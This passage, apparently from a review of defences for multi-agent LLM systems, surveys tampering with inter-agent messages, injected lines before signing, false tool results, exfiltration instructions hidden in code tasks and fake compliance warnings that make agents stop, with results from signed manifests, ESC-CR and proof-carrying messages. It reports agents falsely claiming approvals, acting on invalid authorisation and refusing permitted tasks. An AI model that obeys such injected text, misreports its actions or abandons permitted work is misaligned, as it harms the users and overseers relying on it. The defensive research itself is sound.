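*MIRROR* also doesn't measure the delay from waiting for several copies, or how often honest routes disagree in practice. A gateway that reorders a message's fields would give its copy a different digest, so the scheme needs a canonical form, as signatures do.

Their software also replaces routes that disagree with the majority. An attacker could exploit this by overloading an honest route until it times out and the software replaces it. Lun and colleagues pointed out this risk but didn't test it.

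### A test of signed requirements

Chen and colleagues studied signatures in a system where agents can lose or ignore requirements even without an attack. Only the orchestrator reads the user's request. It writes the requirements in a message, which a relay carries to two workers and a merger. Each worker proposes values for its own settings, and the merger makes the final decision.

Each of the 48 synthetic tasks has three settings, two requirements, some preferences and several distracting sentences, including a withdrawn rule. In one task, the agents decide whether to grant administrator rights, require a security review and open a private network connection for a supplier. One requirement is that the connection must stay off if the review is on.

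The researchers compared five ways of passing on the requirements:

- The orchestrator writes free text.
- It writes structured data, with one entry per requirement.
- It writes the same structured data, and a language model checks the final decision.
- It writes a manifest, in which each requirement consists of a sentence copied from the request and a condition that software can test. Code checks the final decision against every condition.
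- Code also signs the manifest, and the system stops if the signature fails on arrival.

In the furniture example, a manifest entry would quote the planner's sentence about the budget and give the condition "total ≤ 2,000". Code drops any entry whose quotation doesn't occur in the request. When a check finds a violation, the merger gets one chance to correct its decision, and the system abstains if the violation remains.

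The main tests used Qwen3-8B. In some runs, the relay altered one requirement. In others, a worker received a false tool result indicating that the user had revised a requirement, or the merger received one indicating that the requirement was only advice. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the system committed to a decision that violated an original requirement. Each figure comes from 48 runs.

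| Form of the message | No attack | Altered in transit | False result to worker | False result to merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5 | 91.7 | 75.0 | 60.4 |
| Structured data | 56.2 | 91.7 | 64.6 | 52.1 |
| Structured data, model checker | 18.8 | 52.1 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Unsigned manifest | 14.6 | 79.2 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| Signed manifest | 14.6 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 12.5 |

The second column shows the signature's effect most clearly. With an unsigned manifest, the checking code compared the decision with the attacker's condition and approved 79.2 percent of runs that violated the real condition. When the manifest was signed, the system rejected the altered text and committed no violations. The experiment's design also guaranteed this zero, because the attacker had no key.

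The signed system didn't complete any of these tasks correctly, either. It abstained in 97.9 percent of the runs and had no usable manifest in the one remaining run. The signature replaced hidden violations with visible refusals. A company would normally prefer this for payments or access rights, but an attacker who only wants to deny service can still do so by causing refusals.

In the other columns, signing made no difference. Systems using structured messages failed in 56.2 percent of runs even without an attack, because Qwen3-8B often broke requirements it had received correctly. Signed manifests reduced this to 14.6 percent, but mostly because the systems abstained. Both kinds of system reached a correct decision in 43.8 percent of attack-free runs.

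Chen and colleagues report that signed manifests cut the average violation rate across the three attacks from 69.4 to 9.0 percent. That drop combines the effect of the signature with the effect of checking decisions in code, and much of the second effect also appeared when there was no attacker.

Only 2.1 percent of signed manifests failed the signature check after passing through the honest relay, which shortens messages. But every agent had instructions not to modify manifests, so the relay must have left nearly all of the signed content unchanged. Rewording the manifests would have broken their signatures.

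### Results with other models

With signed manifests, gpt-oss-20b, gemma-4-12b and GPT-5.6-luna also had no violations after tampering in transit. With unsigned manifests, violations occurred in 50.0, 91.7 and 75.0 percent of the tampered runs, respectively. Using a language model as a checker hardly helped, because it compared the decision with the altered message. With the checker, the violation rate was 83.3 percent for gpt-oss-20b, the same as without it, and 94.4 percent for gemma-4-12b.

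Without an attack, the manifest had little to correct in these three models and did slight harm. Violation rates were higher with signed manifests than with structured data, at 11.1 versus 2.8 percent for gpt-oss-20b and 16.7 versus 8.3 percent for gemma-4-12b. The orchestrator sometimes extracted a requirement incorrectly, and the code then enforced the error. In 8 of 36 tasks, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable manifest, and its rate of correct decisions fell from 97.2 to 63.9 percent.

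This loss comes mainly from translating sentences into conditions, which a signature doesn't require. The researchers could have signed the structured data directly, but no version of the system did so. For models that follow requirements reliably, that simpler design would give the same protection in transit and probably avoid most of the loss.

### Code and a language model as checkers

Chen and colleagues also compared code with a language model for checking a decision against the requirements. In the runs with signed manifests, both received the same manifest and proposed decision, but the model's verdict did not affect the outcome.

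The false tool results produced 61 first decisions that violated a requirement. The code caught 78.7 percent of them and the model caught 59.0 percent, a difference of 19.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 6.7 to 34.4). On 28 correct decisions, the code's false alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points lower than the model's.

The code evaluates each condition exactly, so its misses come from manifests with missing or wrong conditions. The researchers confirmed this by giving the system perfect manifests, which eliminated violations under every attack and raised the rate of correct decisions without an attack from 43.8 to 60.4 percent.

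The comparison favours code in two ways. Every requirement in these tasks fits a simple formula, but code could not test a manager's request for "comfortable chairs". The researchers also note that a stronger model or a better prompt might have caught more violations. The other models broke too few requirements for a useful comparison (4 cases for gpt-oss-20b and 11 for gemma-4-12b).

### When the text changes before signing

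A signature protects a message only from the moment of signing. It doesn't help if the signer is compromised, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes. An honest agent can also sign a false requirement if someone changed what it read.

Chen and colleagues tested this by adding one line to the request before the orchestrator read it. The line withdrew a requirement, rewrote it or told the orchestrator to leave it out. The table shows violations in percent. The figures for GPT-5.6-luna come from only 12 tasks.

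| Model | Structured, no attack | Structured, added line | Signed, no attack | Signed, added line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2 | 79.2 | 14.6 | 37.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.8 | 72.2 | 11.1 | 63.9 |
| gemma-4-12b | 8.3 | 97.2 | 16.7 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.0 | 75.0 | 8.3 | 75.0 |

In every violation with a signed manifest, the manifest was already wrong when the code signed it. Requiring each entry to quote the request didn't prevent this, because the attacker's line had become part of the request.

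Qwen3-8B committed violations in 37.5 percent of tasks with signed manifests and 41.7 percent of the same tasks with unsigned ones, so its lower figure does not show that the signature protected it better. For gpt-oss-20b the gap was larger, at 63.9 percent with signed manifests and 80.6 percent with unsigned ones, although both versions used identical manifests. The researchers attribute this gap to variation in the later agents' responses, so a difference of that size is weak evidence about the defence.

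In the furniture example, the planner would sign a limit of $20,000 if the attacker had already changed the manager's request. To prevent this, the manager's software would have to sign the request, and the purchasing agent's software would have to check the limit against that request.

### Checking the requirements before signing them

Chen and colleagues propose a set of checks between extracting the requirements and signing them. If any check fails, the code does not sign them. The most effective check looks for sentences in the request that contain words such as "must", "only" or "never", and requires a valid manifest entry for each of those sentences.

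They applied these checks to the recorded runs without calling the models again. The checks blocked all 76 violations that the added line had caused in signed manifests from Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b. They also refused some requests that nobody had tampered with:

| Model | Untampered requests refused (percent) | Would have led to a violation | Would have failed or abstained anyway | Would have succeeded |
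|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8 | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| gemma-4-12b | 22.2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The last three columns count refused requests. Most refusals didn't prevent a useful result, because the system would have broken a requirement or stopped anyway. The rate of correct decisions fell by 8.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 points for gpt-oss-20b, and didn't change for gemma-4-12b.

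The perfect blocking rate is a best case. The researchers took some of the words that the checks look for from the templates that produced the attacks, and they didn't test an attacker who rephrases the added line. The checks also compare the manifest with the request as the orchestrator received it, so if an attacker changed the figure in the manager's own sentence instead of adding a line, the request and manifest would still match.

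## Limiting what an altered message can cause

A forged instruction does less damage if the purchasing agent lacks the power to carry it out. The planner can tell the agent which chairs to buy and who stocks them, while the ordering tool takes the 2,000-dollar limit from the manager's own request and rejects any larger order. An attacker on the link can name the wrong supplier but cannot raise the limit, provided the manager's request reaches the tool by a path the attacker doesn't control. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication*, state the general principle that a message may supply information without gaining authority to widen what the task allows.

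### Delivering, authorising and acting

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) criticises current agent frameworks for letting the model decide what it has authority to do. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three powers that such systems often combine: delivering a message, approving an action, and asking a tool to perform it. A gateway that forwards the planner's order needs only the power to deliver messages.

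In an experiment on 48 tasks, Zhu and colleagues gave four models invalid proofs of authorisation for protected actions such as payments. Claude Sonnet 5 never requested the action, while GPT-5.4 requested it in 0.8 percent of trials, Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1 percent and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2 percent. The tool checked every proof in code, so by design it carried out none of the requests. The request rates show that some models would be unreliable as the only safeguard.

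A tool can also require several approvals. If 𝒬ₓ is the collection of groups whose joint signatures authorise action x, the smallest number of signers an attacker must control is

κ(x) = min |Q| over all groups Q in 𝒬ₓ

Suppose an order above 2,000 dollars needs signatures from any two of the manager, the finance department and the office director. Then κ is 2, and one stolen key is not enough to authorize the order. This assumes that the keys are independent and that honest signers never approve a false claim. As with a single signature, an attacker could still obtain both signatures by altering what the honest signers read.

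### How ESC-CR checks and regenerates code

Xu and colleagues apply the principle to programming in a scheme called ESC-CR (Executable Semantic Commitments with Clean-Room Recovery). In their example, a planner sends a coding agent a description of the interface that its program must use. The attacker leaves the description intact and adds an instruction to send the program's results to an outside address. The scheme works as follows:

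1. Software builds a commitment from the user's task x, the platform's own records E and the local policy P. It contains the program's requirements R, the effects A that the program may have, explicit prohibitions D, and the scope S, such as particular files or network addresses. The planner's message is not an input, so it cannot add a permitted effect.
2. The coding agent writes a program from the task and the message.
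3. A checker outside the model lists the program's effects. It releases the program only if the program meets R and every effect is in A, within S and not in D. An effect that the checker can't identify counts as forbidden.
4. After a rejection, the software excludes the message, the rejected program and anything recorded as derived from them.
5. It compares each claim in the message with the platform's records. It keeps only supported claims and takes their values from the records.
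6. The coding agent writes a new program from the task, the commitment, the supported claims and a short category for the error. The same checker inspects the result, and the system releases nothing if every permitted attempt fails.

The guarantee depends on the checker finding every effect the program could have. For the furniture order, the commitment might allow one purchase of twelve chairs for up to $2,000. An order for $19,000 would fail the check, and the purchasing agent would try again from the manager's request, without the planner's altered message.

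### What ESC-CR achieved

Xu and colleagues tested three small open models on HumanEval and MBPP, using two topologies. In the chain, the coding agent receives one message, and in the "quorum" it receives messages from several agents. Across the experiments, attacks included direct instructions, disguised ones and some written to evade the checker. The table gives the percentage of attacked tasks that ended in a working program with no unauthorised effect, as a range over both datasets and both topologies.

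| Model | Retry with the altered message | Drop the message | Retry from the task alone | ESC-CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0–8.5 | 65.0–86.6 | 66.4–85.4 | 63.0–82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0–3.0 | 52.8–72.6 | 54.6–72.0 | 51.4–70.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0–1.8 | 24.8–30.5 | 25.2–35.4 | 34.4–39.6 |

Retrying with the altered message and rejected program still in the context almost never worked. The coding agent didn't need the message for these tasks, so dropping it did little harm. With both Qwen models, a retry from the task alone beat ESC-CR by 1.8 to 3.4 percentage points. ESC-CR did best with Mistral, although it released one program with an unauthorised effect among the 500 MBPP tasks in each topology, compared with none for the Qwen models.

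ESC-CR's advantage was clearer when the researchers moved an interface detail from the task to the planner's message. Compared with dropping the message, ESC-CR raised success in the chain from 18.5 to 63.0 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, from 32.0 to 55.0 percent for Qwen2.5-3B and from 14.5 to 20.5 percent for Mistral. In the quorum, the gains were 17, 8 and 2 percentage points, respectively.

However, the missing detail was also in the platform's records, where ESC-CR found it. A coding agent that read those records directly might have done as well. ESC-CR cannot recover information that exists only in the altered message.

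In a separate test, the effect checker caught all 5,000 attacked programs and flagged none of 500 harmless ones. An earlier checker based on text patterns caught only 40 attacks. The researchers generated the attacks from ten kinds of code change, so this result doesn't establish that the checker can analyse arbitrary programs.

Xu and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests tool-using agents against injected instructions. Attacks succeeded in 2,239 of 2,240 runs without a defence. With ESC-CR, none succeeded, and the agent completed 1,607 of the attacked tasks securely. But without attacks, the undefended agent completed only 9 of 120 tasks securely, while the agent with ESC-CR completed 88. A security check alone should not improve ordinary performance that much. The undefended setup may have been faulty, or ESC-CR may have helped the agent in other ways, so the comparison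 is weak evidence of the defence's benefit.

To keep resource use equal in the recovery tests, the researchers limited each method to two generations of up to 384 new tokens each. This limit does not include the time the checks take or the work of writing policies and maintaining trusted records.

### Four responses to a suspect message

When a monitor or signature check flags the planner's message, the company's best response depends on whether the purchasing agent can get the same information elsewhere.

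| Response | In the furniture example | What it loses if the agent needs the information |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the message | The agent continues without it | The missing detail, which the agent may guess |
| Stop | The agent places no order | The whole task |
| Ask the sender by another route | The agent holds the order and contacts the planner through a separate channel | Time, or the task if no safe route exists |
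| Regenerate without the message | The agent starts again from the manager's request | Anything the trusted records don't contain |

Dropping a message is risky when it contains a restriction. If the planner's message was the only source of the spending limit, an agent that continues without it has no limit. A hard limit in the ordering tool would prevent the worst overspending, but the agent could still buy the wrong chairs.

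Asking the sender can recover information that no record contains, but it doesn't help if the sender is compromised or the attacker also controls the second route. Zhu and colleagues found support for a related approach, in which software supplies the missing facts. After the tool had refused 257 requests, they gave the models an up-to-date official record, and in all 257 cases the models chose a safe next step, such as seeking confirmation. This shows that models can use a correct record when software supplies it, but not that they would look for one themselves.

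### When stopping helps the attacker

An attacker can use blocked messages, abstentions under signed manifests or failed routes in *MIRROR* to prevent the chair purchase. The attacker can also invent a reason for the agents to stop. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) placed fake compliance warnings in material that agents read during 51 tasks, while the official records still allowed the requested action. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed without the warning but failed with it.

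| Model | Original instructions | Told to prioritise caution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5 | 41.2 |

Telling the models to be cautious made all of them easier to stop. When there was no warning, Gemini completed 96 percent of tasks under either set of instructions, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Xiao ran each task only once per condition, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

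Wording also mattered in some tasks. In seven document tasks, DeepSeek stopped every time it read an explicit warning about a legal hold, but never when the text stated the same hold as plain fact. DeepSeek did not show this effect in a set of publishing tasks.

Xiao then told the agents to check warnings against official records before stopping, and labelled each source with its level of trust. In 15 document tasks with false warnings, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13 percent under the cautious instructions to 100 percent. DeepSeek's rose from 27 to 100 percent and GPT-5.4's from 33 to 73 percent. In the publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31 to 38 percent. Xiao supplied correct trust labels, which a real system would have to determine itself. The warnings were in documents and other content, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with altered messages between agents.

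Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, propose a measure that gives no credit for refusing everything. Each test pairs a prohibited use with an authorised one that the task requires:

C = (1 − D) · A

D is 1 if the prohibited use goes ahead, and A is 1 if the authorised use does. C is 1 only if the system blocks the prohibited use and completes the authorised one. In the paper's tests, a reviewer that looked only for sensitive types of content withheld most prohibited values but never scored 1, because it did not also deliver the authorised values. By this standard, a defence for the purchasing agent must block the 20,000-dollar order and place the legitimate one.

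### Checking whether something happened

Restricting the purchasing agent's powers does not help the payments department check whether the agent's reports are true. If the agent writes that finance approved an order when finance did not, the signature on that message is still valid, because the agent did send it.

Signs of authority can increase an agent's trust in a message without improving its judgment. In an experiment with 24 tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that authenticated, delegated approvals made Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron more likely to choose a protected action based on a false claim, by 33 to 42 percentage points. The increase was similar when the claim was true. A later test that showed only the sender's identity found no consistent increase.

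Proof-Carrying Messages, the protocol that *PCM* describes, backs an agent's claims with records from its separate signing service. The service can only add to its log, and each record comes with a cryptographic proof that it belongs there. The receiver's software then gives each claim one of three results:

- Proven means that a record written by someone other than the agent establishes the claim.
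- Unproven means that the evidence is missing or inconclusive, or that the agent itself is its only source.
- Failed means that the claim is malformed, its evidence is invalid, or the records do not support it.

The first version covers four kinds of claim: a test command succeeded, a named person approved an action, the agent reached a particular network host, or the agent wrote particular content to a file. Agents name their own actions, so an agent could call a harmless file-reading step "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it and cite that approval for a refund. The protocol therefore links the approval to the action itself rather than to its name. When the receiver requires it, the protocol also checks that the approval covers the current request. An earlier version left that check to the receiver, and in testing it accepted an approval for a 5-dollar refund as support for a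 50-dollar one.

Permissions travel in a similar way. A person approves a grant with exact terms, and an agent that passes it on can only narrow them. If the manager's grant allows orders up to 2,000 dollars, the planner can give the purchasing agent a limit of 1,500 but not 20,000. If C₀ is the original set of conditions and Cₙ the last, the requests that satisfy them obey

Sat(Cₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ Sat(C₀)

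A compromised agent can still request anything its grant allows. The first version also has no way to revoke a grant, so a mistaken one stays valid until it expires, up to 24 hours later.

*PCM* reports a benchmark of 926 messages from real tool runs, including 712 lies of 16 kinds. The protocol rejected 626 lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10, missing its goal of accepting none. All ten cited real events that no longer reflected the current state. In five, a test suite had passed but failed after the code changed, and in the other five, somebody had overwritten the file. The protocol marked as proven 76 of the 78 honest claims that had independent evidence. Checking a message took about a millisecond, and a message with one claim was typically 4 to 6 kilobytes. One author designed both the protocol and the lies, so other kinds of deception remain untested.

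A proven claim establishes only that something happened. It cannot show that nothing else happened, or that a successful test command tested anything useful. It also cannot show that the result still holds, though a receiver can reduce this problem by refusing old evidence. If an attacker controls the signing service, the proofs are worthless. The four claim types also leave out most of what agents tell each other, such as whether a supplier has chairs in stock.

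### Harm within the permitted range

Suppose supplier A sells the chairs for 1,200 dollars and supplier B for 1,950. An altered message says that A has none left, so the purchasing agent buys from B. The order is within the limit and both suppliers are approved, but the company pays 750 dollars more than it needed to.

*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) lists such failures separately from injected commands. Its categories include false information that supplies a wrong value for a tool call, and action on a claim that nobody verified. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, point out that defences which restrict tool calls do not protect the agent's judgment. A shopping agent misled by planted reviews can make a poor purchase without a forbidden call. They propose the requirement

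J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where J is the agent's decision, q the user's request, d the data it must read, and δ added content that doesn't change the right answer. A boast about supplier B's reputation should therefore have no effect on the order.

This requirement doesn't cover the false stock report. If A really had no chairs, buying from B would be correct, so even an agent with perfect judgment would make the same mistake. To avoid it, the agent would have to check the stock with A directly.

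A limit on single orders also doesn't stop an attacker from repeating an order. Ten such purchases would each pass the check but together cost the company 7,500 dollars more than necessary. Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness when several agents each held a fragment of a protected record. Checking the fragments one at a time let through 413 of 480 prohibited uses, while checking them together let through none. An ordering tool could likewise track total spending and apply a monthly budget.

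Tighter limits reduce the possible loss but leave the agent less to decide. If the manager fixed the supplier, model and price in advance, a false stock report could delay the order but not redirect it. However, the agent also couldn't switch suppliers when A really had sold out.
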